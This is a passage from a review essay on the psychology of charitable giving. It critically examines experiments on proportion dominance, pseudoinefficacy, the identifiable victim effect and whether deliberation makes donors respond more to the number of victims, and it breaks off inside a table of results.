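The other 72 students answered both sets of questions, with similar results, and in a statistical analysis perceived usefulness explained their greater motivation. In the second experiment, 36 people compared four versions of one emergency, each with a smaller group of victims than the last. Their motivation rose as the group shrank, and usefulness again explained the change better than sympathy, distress or a sense of responsibility. *Emotional reactions, perceived impact and perceived responsibility mediate the identifiable victim effect* (Erlandsson, Björklund and Bäckström, 2015), a follow-up with real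 money, largely confirmed the pattern.

People who prefer to save 10 birds out of 12 therefore seem to believe they are choosing the more effective project. *Underlying psychological mechanisms of helping effects* (Erlandsson, 2015) summarises another experiment, in which participants had to divide five Swedish kronor unevenly between two projects. Those who favoured the higher proportion gave more weight to effectiveness when explaining their choice than those who favoured the lower one. Both projects save the same number of birds, so this belief is mistaken, and an appeal that arouses more sympathy would not correct it.

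Changing how useful help seems may not change behaviour much, though. The proportion saved changed ratings of usefulness by 1.9 standard deviations but support by less than 0.5. Ziano and colleagues also found, when they repeated the refugee study, that a small proportion doesn't always put people off.

### Thinking about the people left out

Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015) studied the second kind of discouragement in *Pseudoinefficacy*. They use the term for the reduced satisfaction people get from helping some victims when they know of others who cannot be helped. It is "pseudo" because the help does just as much good either way.

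In their largest experiment, 543 Americans saw photographs of named children, imagined donating to help one or two of them, and predicted their warm glow on a scale from 0 to 100. In one version, a child called Ofelo faced starvation, and six other children needed clean water and medicine but the donor could not help them. Participants rated one version first and then all the others.

| Children helped | Children out of reach | Mean warm glow, first version only | Mean warm glow, same people rating every version |
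|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 54.9 | 53.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| 1 | 6 | 47.1 | 45.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 55.8 | 53.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 60.4 | 51.4 |

People rated the warm glow of helping one child about 8 points lower when six other children were out of reach. The evidence is strong where the same people rated every version (p < 0.0001) but weaker in comparisons between separate groups. Västfjäll and colleagues mark the first three means in the third column as reliably different from one another, but the standard deviations they report imply p-values of roughly 0.06 for the gap between none and six out of reach, and 0.3 for the gap between none and one. When separate groups imagined helping two children, a third child out of reach did not lower the ratings.

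The table also shows that the number of children helped had little effect on warm glow. Helping two children instead of one raised it from 54.9 to 55.8, which would make b about 0.02, the same as in the bird study. So even if an appeal eliminated pseudoinefficacy, donors might still get no more satisfaction from helping two children than from helping one.

In two further experiments, students in Oregon expected more warm glow from helping a single child than from helping six children while a seventh received no help. The question about the single child always came last, so the order may have contributed. But the students had just rated the same kind of donation with one child who could not be helped, and could easily have noticed that they were still helping one child.

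Drop-in-the-bucket thinking could explain some of this, because one child out of seven is a smaller share than one out of one. Västfjäll and colleagues argue against that explanation because the effect appears even when people can help half the children or more. This argument is weak, since ratings of usefulness evidently respond to proportions, and half is still less than all. A better test replaced the six unreachable children with other pictures. Neutral shapes did not lower the warm glow, but unpleasant pictures unrelated to the child, such as one of a shark, did. These pictures don't change the share of children helped, so bad feelings from another source can evidently reduce the satisfaction of helping.

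Västfjäll and colleagues measured donations in only one of these experiments. Students in Gothenburg received 70 kronor in coins and read an appeal for one child, or for two children of whom only one would receive the money. They offered 26.5 kronor for the single child and 20.2 kronor when there were two. The paper later calls these donations hypothetical, although the students had coins and an envelope to put them in. Students who read about two children didn't know which one they would be helping, and that uncertainty could have reduced their offers.

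*Whoever Saves One Life Saves the World* (Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, reports that some people help less when they learn of children they can't help, while others become more determined to help those they can, so an average could hide both reactions.

The 2015 paper suggests several remedies but doesn't test them. A charity could leave out the larger need, and the paper criticises one for printing "3 million in need" above a picture of a starving child. It could also remind donors that their bad feelings come from the children they can't help. Or it could ask them to imagine two children drowning, one within reach and one too far away, and then ask whether the second would be a reason not to save the first. The last two remedies are more promising for anyone concerned about scale, because they let donors know how large the problem is.

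### Describing what the money does

The best-known experiments on concrete detail are in *The donor is in the details* (Cryder, Loewenstein and Scheines, 2013). The researchers paid 119 passers-by in an American city $2 each and invited them to give some of it to Oxfam, an international aid charity. Some read that Oxfam provides a broad range of aid across the world. Others read that, for example, it gives villagers in West Africa access to clean water. People gave $0.48 on average after reading the general description and $0.88 after reading the specific one.

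A second experiment, with 94 people, compared Oxfam's general description with an appeal from Nothing But Nets, which supplies mosquito nets to families in Africa. People gave an average of $0.74 to Nothing But Nets and $0.40 to Oxfam. The appeals came from different charities as well as differing in detail, so people may simply have preferred malaria prevention. The differences in both experiments were only just statistically significant.

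In both experiments, people who read the specific description felt more sympathy and found it easier to picture how the charity would use their money. To test whether perceived impact mattered separately, Cryder and colleagues asked 197 people online for hypothetical donations to Oxfam. One group read that Oxfam provides access to "clean" water, another read the same sentence with "bottled" instead of "clean", and a third read no example.

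| Example in the appeal | Mean offer | Perceived impact (1 to 7) | Ease of picturing the use (1 to 7) | Sympathy (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7.54 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Clean water | $10.25 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Bottled water | $6.95 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 5.4 |

Bottled water was as easy to picture as clean water but did not raise donations, so vivid details apparently help only if people also think that what they describe does some good. This evidence is fairly persuasive because the researchers changed the perceived impact instead of relying only on correlations. But "bottled" may put people off for other reasons, such as waste or expense.

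The correlations in all three experiments also supported impact over sympathy as the explanation, but participants rated both after deciding what to give. Someone who had just given generously might justify the gift by saying it would make a difference. Cryder and colleagues tested this and found somewhat more support for their own explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the first experiment, the detail about water did not reliably change how much people thought *their own* donation would help (3.2 against 2.8 out of 7), which is the question that comes closest to measuring futility.

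None of the three experiments varied the number of people a donation would help, so they don't measure b.

Evidence from real fundraising is less encouraging. In a field experiment, the American charity Freedom from Hunger mailed two rounds of appeals to previous donors. Some letters told the story of one person the charity had helped. Others had a slightly shorter story and a paragraph about scientific research on the charity's impact. Average donations did not change. This is compatible with Cryder and colleagues' findings, because a description of a study is less concrete than a description of a well, and the shorter story might have cancelled out any benefit from the research paragraph. Still, the result suggests that telling donors about evidence of a charity's effectiveness is not enough to make them feel that their gift is effective.

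### Perceived cost and benefit

A donor who believes a gift will help still has to decide whether it is worth the money. Caserotti, Rubaltelli and Slovic (2019) measured both sides of this decision in *How decision context changes the balance between cost and benefit*. They asked 327 Americans online about hypothetical gifts of $75 to cancer research and $15 to an amateur baseball league. Some people saw one appeal and others saw both.

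Of those who saw only the appeal for cancer research, 44% were willing to give, compared with 71% of those who saw it beside the baseball league. The perceived benefit of the $75 gift rose from 4.6 to 5.6 on a seven-point scale, while its perceived cost hardly changed (5.2 and 4.8). On average, people rated the gift's cost to themselves higher than its benefit to others when they saw the appeal alone, but lower when they saw both.

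A second study, with 686 people, set the cancer donation at $50 and varied the amount requested for a baseball league. Half of those who saw the cancer appeal alone would give to it, compared with 81%, 82% and 87% of those who saw it next to a baseball appeal for $20, $50 and $80, respectively. This time, the cancer donation also felt less costly to people who saw it next to the baseball appeal, on a measure that included whether they would rather spend the money on something else.

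These participants were not told what $75 or $50 would achieve. Caserotti and colleagues made the same gift seem more beneficial just by putting a less important cause next to it. Perceived benefit is therefore an unreliable guide to actual benefit, and a charity could make a gift seem more beneficial by choosing a less important cause to compare it with. Showing what the money achieves gives donors better reasons to feel that their gift is beneficial, provided the description includes the number of people helped.

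### One gift described in three ways

Suppose a mosquito net costs $5 and protects two people, so a $50 gift protects 20. Worldwide, 200 million people need nets, at a total cost of $500 million. In one village, 400 people need them, at a cost of $1,000. (These figures are invented for the example.)

| How the appeal describes the gift | What $50 does |
|---|---|
| Share of the global need | Meets 0.00001% of it |
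| Share of the village's need | Meets 5% of it |
| Items delivered | Provides ten nets, which protect 20 people |

The first description makes the gift look futile, though the gift protects the same number of people in all three. A fundraiser would probably choose the second or third, and could go further by describing a hamlet of 20 people, where the same $50 would meet the whole need. That may appeal to donors in the same way the whole rations did in Diederich and colleagues' experiment.

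Suppose that only 2 million people in the world need nets. The $50 gift then meets 0.001% of the global need, a hundred times the previous share, while the village and item descriptions stay the same. Donors who go by the global share will find the smaller problem more attractive, which would make b negative. Describing the gift only in terms of the village or the nets removes the discouragement, but donors who see only those descriptions can't respond to the size of the problem, so their b with respect to the number in need must be zero.

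Whether that matters depends on the decision. For someone deciding whether to give $50 for nets, the important number is 20, and the worldwide total has little bearing on how much good the gift does. A government deciding how much to spend on malaria needs the total. The total also matters to donors choosing a cause, since it affects how much more money the cause can use.

Describing a gift as a share of a small group's need can also mislead donors about how many people it helps. If another charity paid $25 per net, $50 would buy two nets and protect four people. If those four people made up one household, the charity could truthfully say that the gift met the household's entire need, while the cheaper charity could claim to meet only 5% of a village's. A donor who chose the larger share would protect four people instead of 20. Stating the number of people protected in both appeals would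 reveal the difference.

An appeal could state the total need once and then describe what the gift achieves. Västfjäll and colleagues' results suggest that mentioning the people a gift can't help would reduce donors' warm glow somewhat, but they used between one and six identified children, and it's unclear whether a figure like 200 million would have the same effect. This approach would succeed if donations rose with the number of people the gift helps and donors could still say roughly how many others need help.

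Outside charity, it can be harder to show people something concrete that their contribution achieves. Ten nets protect 20 people whatever other donors do, but a single vote rarely changes the result of an election. A household that cuts its emissions does help, but nobody can identify the person it protects. Organisers can describe what thousands of people will achieve together, but each person may then feel again that their own part is too small to matter. Efforts to prevent human extinction have a similar problem, since success would produce no visible result that could be traced to any one contribution.

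## Do statistics weaken a victim's story?

An appeal that pairs one child's story with the size of the problem gives donors both a reason to care and a sense of scale. The best-known test of this combination suggests that the numbers weaken the story's effect, but the test was small and used an unusual set of numbers. Later research also casts doubt on whether the story had much of an advantage in the first place.

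### Rokia and the 21 million

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) ran the test as the third of four studies in *Sympathy and callousness*. An experimenter approached people sitting alone at a university in Pennsylvania and offered them $5 to complete a survey about technological products, unrelated to charity. Each of the 159 participants then received five one-dollar bills, an envelope and a letter about the international charity Save the Children. They could put any of the money in the envelope before sealing it and handing it back.

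Some participants read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others read statistics about hunger and displacement in Africa, and a third group read both.

| What participants read | Mean donation out of $5 |
|---|---|
| Rokia's story | $2.38 |
| Statistics | $1.14 |
| Rokia's story and the statistics | $1.43 |

Rokia's story alone raised more than the statistics alone (p < 0.01) and more than the two together (p < 0.05). The two together did not raise reliably more than the statistics alone. Adding statistics to the story cut the average gift by 95 cents, or 40%.

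That estimate is imprecise. Small and colleagues don't report how much donations varied in this study, but in their first study the standard deviation was about $2. If donations varied about as much here and the three groups were the same size, the true fall could be from about 20 cents to $1.70.

The statistics also had little to do with Rokia. They covered more than three million children short of food in Malawi, three million hungry people in Zambia, four million Angolans who had fled their homes and 11 million people in Ethiopia who needed food. None of these roughly 21 million people were in Mali. According to the letter about Rokia, any donation would go to her, so a participant who took this literally would conclude that the gift could not help the others.

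Some participants may have been confused about where their donations would go. In the first study, which used the same descriptions, everyone also read that donations would relieve the food crisis in "Southern Africa and Ethiopia". If the letter in the third study included that sentence, it might have puzzled anyone who knew that Mali is in West Africa.

People in the study therefore read about one child they could help and millions they couldn't. The results may not apply to statistics about other children in Rokia's village or about how many meals $5 buys.

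The gap between $2.38 and $1.14 also doesn't isolate the effect of identifying a victim. Rokia's appeal included a photograph and a promise that the donor's gift would change her life through food, education and medical care. The statistical appeal included no description of what a donation would do.

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, had tried to remove such differences. In one experiment, participants who had kept their money could give some of it to others who had lost theirs, known to them only by number. They gave more when the recipient's number had already been drawn than when it was still to be drawn. In another, people gave more towards a house for a poor family when they read that the charity Habitat for Humanity "has selected" a family than when they read that it "will select" one. Neither group learned who the family was. If these results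 are sound, people help a definite person more readily even when they know nothing about that person, but these experiments did not test the effect of a face and a story.

### Why the numbers might do harm

Small and colleagues favor the explanation that numbers weaken the influence of sympathy. According to *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, a paper on charitable giving, people attach feelings more easily to an identified victim because the mental picture is more concrete. In Small and colleagues' account, statistics then make donors more analytical, so they rely less on their feelings when choosing an amount, and the statistics arouse too little feeling of their own to offset this. Small and colleagues report no measure of feelings for this study. Their argument rests partly on another study, in which people who did arithmetic before reading about Rokia gave less than people who had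 been describing their feelings.

A second explanation is proportion dominance. A donor who reads only about Rokia can help the only victim in view, but a donor who also reads the statistics sees her as one of 21 million. Small and colleagues accept that this probably contributed but doubt it is the whole explanation, because doing arithmetic about moving objects shouldn't make anyone think of a larger group of victims.

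Pseudoinefficacy could also explain the fall, because the statistics remind donors of people they can't help. Unlike proportion dominance, it predicts that reminders of people in an unrelated group can have the same effect. Someone upset about earthquake victims in Asia may enjoy helping Rokia less, even though those victims don't make her a smaller share of Africa's hungry children.

The table shows how the average gift would change under each explanation if a charity added different statistics to Rokia's story. Nobody appears to have run this comparison.

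| Statistics added to Rokia's story | If numbers weaken sympathy | If donors judge by share | If donors mind who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly rainfall in Mali | Falls | No change | No change |
| Earthquake victims in Asia | Falls | No change | Falls |
| Other hungry people in Africa | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Small and colleagues used only the kind of statistics in the last row, where all three explanations predict the same result, so their study can't distinguish between the explanations.

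Some people may also have had a sensible reason to give less. A person who learns that 11 million Ethiopians need food might decide that helping one girl in Mali is not the best use of $5. They couldn't redirect the donation through the letter, so they could act on that decision only by keeping the money.

Small and colleagues based their prediction partly on Kogut and Ritov's finding that one child and a group of children received equal amounts when people saw both appeals. They add that fewer people gave, and the average gift was lower, when people saw both appeals than when they saw only one. So the amounts apparently became equal at least partly because the single child received less.

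### Does the story have an advantage to lose?

Statistics can remove an identified victim's advantage only if that advantage exists. In *The identifiable victim effect*, Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 results and found a small effect. The correlation between identifying a victim and helping was 0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect appeared reliable mainly under certain conditions, such as when an appeal asked for money and showed a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for the need. Rokia's appeal fits that description closely.

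Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed those results to check for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive findings. According to Gilad Feldman's summary in a signed peer review of another paper, the reanalysis found moderate evidence of publication bias and a corrected correlation of 0.002, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.004. The data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Feldman also notes that the three largest studies in the meta-analysis found almost no effect. One of them had 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004.

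The corrected figure looks more exact than it is. A correlation from 12,802 people has a margin of error of nearly 0.02 either way, several times the width of the interval. The interval is narrow because the method averages over several statistical models, including some in which the effect is exactly zero, and the data favoured those models. An average near zero could also hide an effect that occurs only under certain conditions, such as those Lee and Feeley listed.

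Maier and colleagues therefore also ran a preregistered replication of Small and colleagues' work. The replication tested whether people would offer more to an identified victim than to statistical victims, and whether teaching people about the identifiable victim effect or adding statistics to the victim's story would change their offers.

Participants offered no more to the identified victim than to statistical victims. The partial eta squared was 0.000, with a 95% interval up to 0.003, which corresponds to about 0.11 standard deviations in a comparison of two groups. In Pennsylvania, the gap between donations to Rokia and donations in response to statistics was probably about 0.6 standard deviations. The interventions made no reliable difference either.

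This result is stronger evidence against the identifiable victim effect than against the claim that adding statistics weakens a story. If a story raises no more money than statistics do, it has no advantage for added statistics to remove. A reader who still believes that some stories have a large advantage could say that Maier and colleagues didn't have such a story, and so didn't test what happens when numbers accompany one. But that reader now has to show that such stories exist, because Small and colleagues' own story was supposed to be the example.

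### Real money and imaginary money

The most important difference between the two experiments is that Small and colleagues' participants gave away real dollar bills, while Maier and colleagues' participants only said what they would give. Feldman himself calls the replication "conceptual". An imaginary gift costs nothing, so most people may name a generous sum whatever they read. A story could then do little to raise that sum, as may have happened in the large replication of Kogut and Ritov's study.

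Still, using hypothetical donations doesn't always hide the effect. Kogut and Ritov found their original result with them, and that result would be hard to explain except as chance if hypothetical donations were too insensitive to show a difference.

Real donations outside the laboratory are a better check. Lesner and Rasmussen (2014), in *The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving*, sent 25,797 of a charity's past donors a letter about either one identifiable victim or a statistical victim. The letter about an identifiable victim did not raise significantly more money. The two letters also did not differ in their effect on donations to the charity's other campaigns, so the story did not bring in extra money later either.

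In the Pennsylvania experiment, a story raised twice as much as statistics did. Lesner and Rasmussen would almost certainly have noticed a difference that large in their mailing of over 25,000 letters. A smaller effect is harder to rule out, because many people throw such letters away unread, so the wording can't affect them. Previous donors may also have formed an opinion of the charity long before the letter arrives, unlike a student who has just received $5 and has never thought about Rokia.

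*The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) also found no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many in their effects on emotion, helping or support for a policy. The paper suggests that less analytical people may respond more to a single victim, while people who want their money to achieve as much as possible may respond more to statistics. An average over both groups would then show little difference.

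Other experiments suggest that identifying a victim can strengthen people's emotions without increasing their donations. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* lists several such studies. A child's picture and description aroused stronger emotions but did not raise the amount people were willing to donate. In one of the studies, people read either a description of a hospital's work or a personal letter from parents whose child had cancer. The letter aroused more emotion but appears to have reduced willingness to donate. If stronger emotions don't reliably increase donations, weakened sympathy is a less convincing explanation for a 40% fall in giving.

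Some recent studies do find an effect. *Happy to help—if it's not too sad* (Sabato and Kogut, 2021) found that people put in a negative mood gave more to identified victims than to unidentified ones, while people in a positive mood showed no such preference. Emotional reactions followed the same pattern. An effect that depends on the reader's mood could appear in one experiment but not in another. The result could also be a chance finding of the kind the reanalysis warns about, although the pattern appeared in both of the paper's studies.

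An atlas of replications kept by FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists Maier and colleagues' experiment as the only replication of Small and colleagues' paper, so it seems nobody has repeated the study with real money and the same three appeals. Such an experiment would be cheap. Until someone runs it, statistics may still turn out to reduce real gifts, but on the present evidence a fall of 40% is unlikely to be typical.

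### Evidence that the charity works

Besides the size of the problem, a charity can supplement a story with evidence that its work succeeds, as Freedom from Hunger did in a field experiment. Average donations didn't change, but Karlan and Wood (2017) report in *The Effect of Effectiveness* that donors differed in their response. When the letter mentioned scientific evidence, previous large donors became more likely to give and gave more, while previous small donors became less likely to give.

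*Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports a sample of 21,643 people. The evidence raised the average gift by 14% ($12.98, from $92.17) among people who had previously given more than $100. Among those who had given less, the share who gave fell by 1.4 percentage points, from 27.5%.

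Karlan and Wood suggest that some donors give for the warm glow, which analysis interferes with, while others want to do good and respond to evidence that they are doing it. This fits the results, but the researchers could not randomly assign the size of people's past gifts. Large donors may also be richer, better educated or more used to reading reports. The charity could still use the finding without knowing the reason, by sending the evidence only to people who have given $100 or more.

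One version of the letter replaced part of the victim's story with evidence. *the effect of effectiveness information on charitable giving*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces part of the wording. The story was about Rita, a poor woman who wanted a loan. One version had a paragraph about how others would have turned her down, with the line "Five hungry children and a small plot of mango trees don't count as collateral." The other version replaced that paragraph with one about independent researchers and their randomised evaluation. Small donors may have disliked the research, or they may have missed the details about Rita that it replaced.

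The evidence paragraph did not include how many people were poor or how many the charity could not reach. If the paragraph made small donors give less, the reason therefore cannot be a larger denominator or pseudoinefficacy. The remaining explanations are weakened sympathy or the loss of part of the story.

### When does a combination do better?

A charity can also combine a story with an argument. Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues tested this in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (2020). The team included Slovic, one of the researchers behind the Rokia study, and the philosopher Peter Singer. They modelled their emotional appeal on Rokia's. Their rational appeal used Singer's argument that someone who would wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child should also help children far away. It added that evolution may explain why people care more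 about those nearby, but that this explanation is no reason to think distance matters morally.

The researchers recruited 1,260 Americans and analysed the answers of the 975 who passed checks on attention and speed. Each participant had a chance of winning $100 and decided in advance how much of it to give to a charity that works on global poverty, so the choice involved real money for anyone who won.

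| Appeal | Mean donation out of $100 |
|---|---|
| None | $35.66 |
| Argument | $41.83 |
| Child's story | $45.51 |
| Story, then argument | $43.94 |
| Argument, then story | $47.40 |

The story and the argument each raised donations, although the evidence for the argument was weaker (p = 0.036 on a one-sided test for an increase). The team had expected the story followed by the argument to do best, as it had in a pilot study. In the larger experiment, that combination did no better than either appeal alone, and the order of the two made no reliable difference.

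Adding the argument after the story also did little harm. Based on the standard errors that Lindauer and colleagues report, it could have changed donations by anything from a fall of about $8 to a rise of about $5. A fall of 40%, as in the Rokia study, would have been about $18. So careful reasoning can follow a story without greatly reducing donations, at least when the reasoning supports the request. The statistics in Rokia's letter gave no reason to help her, and arguably gave a reason to help someone else.

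*When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (Freling et al., 2020) combined many experiments from general research on persuasion that compared stories with statistics. Anecdotes had more influence when people were emotionally engaged, for instance by a severe threat to health, and statistics had more influence when they were not. A charity appeal about a starving child is one of the emotionally engaging cases.

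The most favourable result for messages that combine a story with statistics comes from *Testing the Persuasiveness of Evidence* (Mike Allen and colleagues, 2000), which found that the combination persuaded readers more than either did alone. The messages in that study argued for a conclusion. In such a message, the story shows what the claim means for someone, and the statistics show that this person is not an exception. Readers of a famine appeal rarely doubt that the famine is real, so statistics have less to add. The appeal also asks for a donation, which costs readers money, rather than only their agreement.

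Combining a story with statistics is therefore most likely to work when readers might suspect the victim is unusual and when the numbers support the requested action. A vaccine campaign could tell the story of one sick child, then give the number of cases and the share the vaccine prevents.

### More consistent, less generous

Small and colleagues point out that there is no correct amount to give, so no one can say whether people give too much to Rokia or too little to everyone else. They call the inconsistency between the two a bias. Adding statistics to Rokia's story reduced that bias by narrowing the gap in donations between an appeal with Rokia and one without her from $1.24 to 29 cents. The gap narrowed because people gave less to Rokia, and donations for the millions of other victims did not rise.

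There is also a case for using the story on its own. A charity that uses one child to raise money for a general cause may do more for the statistical victims than a charity that describes them, if describing them leads people to give less overall. In the Pennsylvania study, 100 people would have given $238 after reading about Rokia and $114 after reading the statistics. In Ethiopia, the $238 would have bought about twice as much food. But the letter promised the money to Rokia. A charity that wants to spend it elsewhere has to present the child as an example from the start, and that might make the story less effective.

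Greater consistency between two ways of describing victims is also different from scope sensitivity. The study can't measure scope sensitivity because everyone who saw the statistics saw the same figure of 21 million people.

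## Does deliberate thinking make people more sensitive to numbers?

Asking people to think before they give seems an obvious remedy if feelings respond to a victim's face but hardly at all to the number of victims. The idea owes much to *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004), which distinguished valuation by feeling from valuation by calculation. On this account, people who rely on feeling respond to whether something is present but barely to how much of it there is, so b is close to zero. People who calculate keep responding as the quantity grows.

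The best-known experiment in *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* asked people what they would donate to save one panda or four. Some people saw a picture of each panda, while others saw a dot for each. Those who saw dots offered more for four pandas than for one. Those who saw pictures offered $19.49 for one and $18.95 for four, according to the retail blog Rimtailing (2012). These amounts give a b of about −0.02.

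Another experiment changed people's frame of mind instead of the appeal. Participants either solved arithmetic problems or described their feelings about various words, then said what they would pay for a set of five or ten Madonna CDs. Those who had done arithmetic offered more for ten CDs than for five, but the number of CDs made little difference to what the others offered.

The FORRT atlas lists only one replication of this work, by Feldman and Tam (2021), and describes its outcome as mixed. That study repeated the experiment comparing music books with cash, not the panda experiment. As in the original, the monetary value of the books affected people's answers less than the amount of cash did. The effect was small both times, explaining about 2% of the variation in answers in 2004 and 1% in 2021.

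Other researchers agree that feeling and calculation differ but describe the difference another way. In *System 1 Is Not Scope Insensitive*, Schley, de Langhe and Long (2020) argue that quick, intuitive judgment registers which quantities are larger, while slower judgment also registers by how much. On this view, people judging intuitively respond to rank, as some residents of Herrin seem to have done, and whether they look sensitive to scale depends on which other quantities they have in mind. In *Affective Boundaries of Scope Insensitivity*, Chang and Pham (2018) propose that feelings dominate mainly in decisions close to the self and weaken with distance in time, space or social relation. If so, people should be more sensitive to the number of distant victims than to the number of nearby ones. Distance alone isn't enough, though, since the shoppers in Atlanta valued waterfowl in the Southwest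 with almost no regard for number.

Researchers have tried to make people deliberate in four ways: giving them arithmetic before an unrelated decision (a calculation prime), allowing them more time or telling them to think carefully, teaching them about a bias, and leading them through a structured reasoning exercise. Only a structured exercise shows people how to use the number of victims to reach an answer, so there is little reason to expect the same results from all four.

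### Arithmetic before a donation

Small and colleagues used Hsee and Rottenstreich's priming task in the last of their four studies, with 165 people on a university campus in Pennsylvania. Some solved five problems, such as how far an object travels in 360 seconds at five feet per minute. Others gave one-word answers to questions such as what they felt when they heard the word "baby". Participants then read either the description of Rokia, the girl in Mali, or the statistics about hunger in Africa, and could give away any part of the $5 they had just earned.

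The table sets the results beside those of the first study, in which some people read a short lesson about the identifiable victim effect.

| Study | What people did first | Mean gift to Rokia | Mean gift to statistical victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| 1 | Lesson about the bias | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| 4 | Questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| 4 | Arithmetic | $1.19 | $1.54 |

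People gave Rokia about half as much after doing arithmetic as after answering questions about feelings. Gifts to statistical victims barely differed between the two groups. The reported statistics imply a 95% interval of about 35 cents to $1.95 for the difference in gifts to Rokia.

Everyone in the fourth study answered one of the two questionnaires, so its results alone don't show whether the arithmetic reduced gifts to Rokia or the questions about feelings increased them. People in the first and third studies, who answered no questionnaire, gave her $2.83 and $2.38 on average. These amounts are closer to the $2.34 given after questions about feelings than to the amount given after arithmetic, which suggests that the arithmetic reduced gifts. But these were different people on different occasions, and averages from groups this small can easily be 50 cents too high or too low.

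There is also reason to be wary of priming in general. In 2014, the Many Labs collaboration tried to replicate 13 effects from psychology. Ten held up clearly and one weakly. The two that failed were both priming effects, one using the American flag and the other a picture of money. A 2012 study tried to prime analytic thinking with a picture of Rodin's *The Thinker* and reported that it made people less religious, but a 2017 replication with over 900 people found no such effect. These failures don't refute Small and colleagues' result, because solving five problems takes more thought than glancing at a picture of a statue. But they do make a single study with about 40 people per group a weak basis for advice.

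Even if the result is sound, it shows little sensitivity to scale. After doing arithmetic, people gave 29% more to roughly 21 million statistical victims than to one child. Taken literally, that puts b at about 0.015, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The two appeals also differed in many ways besides the number of victims.

Arithmetic may be more useful for pricing a set of CDs than for deciding how much to donate. Someone who would pay $10 for one CD can multiply by the number in the set. A donor with $5 has no similar rule, because the gift does about as much good however many people are hungry. Calculating could make the donor respond less to Rokia's photograph without giving them a reason to donate more to anyone else.

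Stephan Dickert's research on donations fits this explanation. In five studies reported in *Two Routes to the Perception of Need* (2008), he varied how people processed an appeal, for instance by occupying their attention with a second task or by priming them. He concluded that deliberation can disrupt sympathy and weaken its connection to the size of a gift. Feelings focused on the self, such as expecting to regret not helping, influenced donations however people processed the appeal. Deliberation therefore seems to affect mainly feelings about the victim.

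### Teaching people about the bias

Teaching people about a bias at least addresses the decision they are about to make. In Small and colleagues' first study, half of the 121 participants read that people usually react more strongly to specific people with problems than to statistics. The lesson contrasted Baby Jessica, a child who fell into a well in Texas and drew over $700,000 in donations, with the thousands of children who would die in car accidents in the coming year.

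The lesson cut gifts to Rokia by 52% and left gifts to statistical victims about the same. It made people more consistent, but only by lowering the larger gifts. If half of a charity's donors saw each appeal, the lesson would reduce its income by about a third.

The lesson affected participants' feelings less clearly than their gifts. It had no reliable effect on their ratings of how upset, sympathetic and touched they were, their sense of moral responsibility, or whether giving was appropriate (p = 0.63). People may have felt much the same about Rokia but trusted the feeling less. Small and colleagues point out that feelings predicted gifts best among people who read about her without the lesson, where the correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups. But with about 30 people per group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

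Participants may also have taken the lesson as a hint. Someone told that people give more to identified victims might conclude that these gifts are too large, and so give less. Small and colleagues tested this in a second study with 99 people, who each read one of two versions of the lesson. One version said that people react more strongly to specific victims, and the other that they react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no reliable difference, and the average gifts in the four groups ranged only from $1.00 to $1.43.

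That result rules out less than it seems to. With about 25 people per group, the study could have missed a difference of 50 cents. Both versions also told participants, just before asking them for money, that people treat victims inconsistently. Participants could avoid this inconsistency by giving less to Rokia or more to the others, and giving less costs nothing. Everyone in the second study received the lesson, so the study can't confirm that teaching reduced gifts at all. Maier and colleagues' much larger replication, which used hypothetical donations, found no reliable effect of teaching.

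### More time and harder thinking

Giving people longer to decide is the most literal way to encourage deliberation. Most research on it examines generosity and cooperation without varying how many people benefit. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported in 2012 that people who had to decide quickly contributed more to a shared pool of money than people who had to wait. Gustav Tinghög and colleagues found no such effect in 2013. In 2020, Amanda Kvarven and colleagues combined 82 experiments on intuition and cooperation and found a small overall effect, but no clear effect without the six experiments that encouraged people to rely on emotion.

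So encouraging emotion may raise generosity even if extra time doesn't lower it. This makes the lack of a control group in Small and colleagues' fourth study more important, because the questions about feelings might also have raised generosity. Charities also have little reason to fear that donors who take their time will give less, or to expect those donors to notice the number of victims.

Thinking can also make people more generous when their first reaction is unsympathetic. Small and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Linda Skitka and others in which people decided whether to subsidise drugs for patients with AIDS. When distracted by a second task, both liberals and conservatives were less willing to help patients they blamed for their illness. Without the distraction, liberals helped these patients as much as the others, while conservatives still helped them less. Small and colleagues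 suggest that deliberation might similarly help victims from distant countries, for whom people often feel little sympathy at first.

In *Thinking, good and bad?*, Moche, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of deliberation using appeals with different numbers of victims. They recruited 245 students in Israel and 655 people, mainly students, in Sweden. Participants read about either one three-year-old with cancer or eight, with each child's name, age and photograph. They entered a raffle for prizes worth about $30 and said how much of a prize they would donate if they won.

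One group decided straight away. Moche and colleagues told a second group to consider the decision well and rely only on rational considerations, which they call unguided deliberation. In what they call guided deliberation, a third group rated how much each of four things should count: their empathy, the number of children in need, the scope of the problem and their identification with the case. The table counts a refusal to donate as an offer of zero.

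| Instructions | Israel, one child (shekels) | Israel, eight children (shekels) | Sweden, one child (kronor) | Sweden, eight children (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 39 | 130 | 121 |
| Think rationally | 44 | 50 | 109 | 134 |
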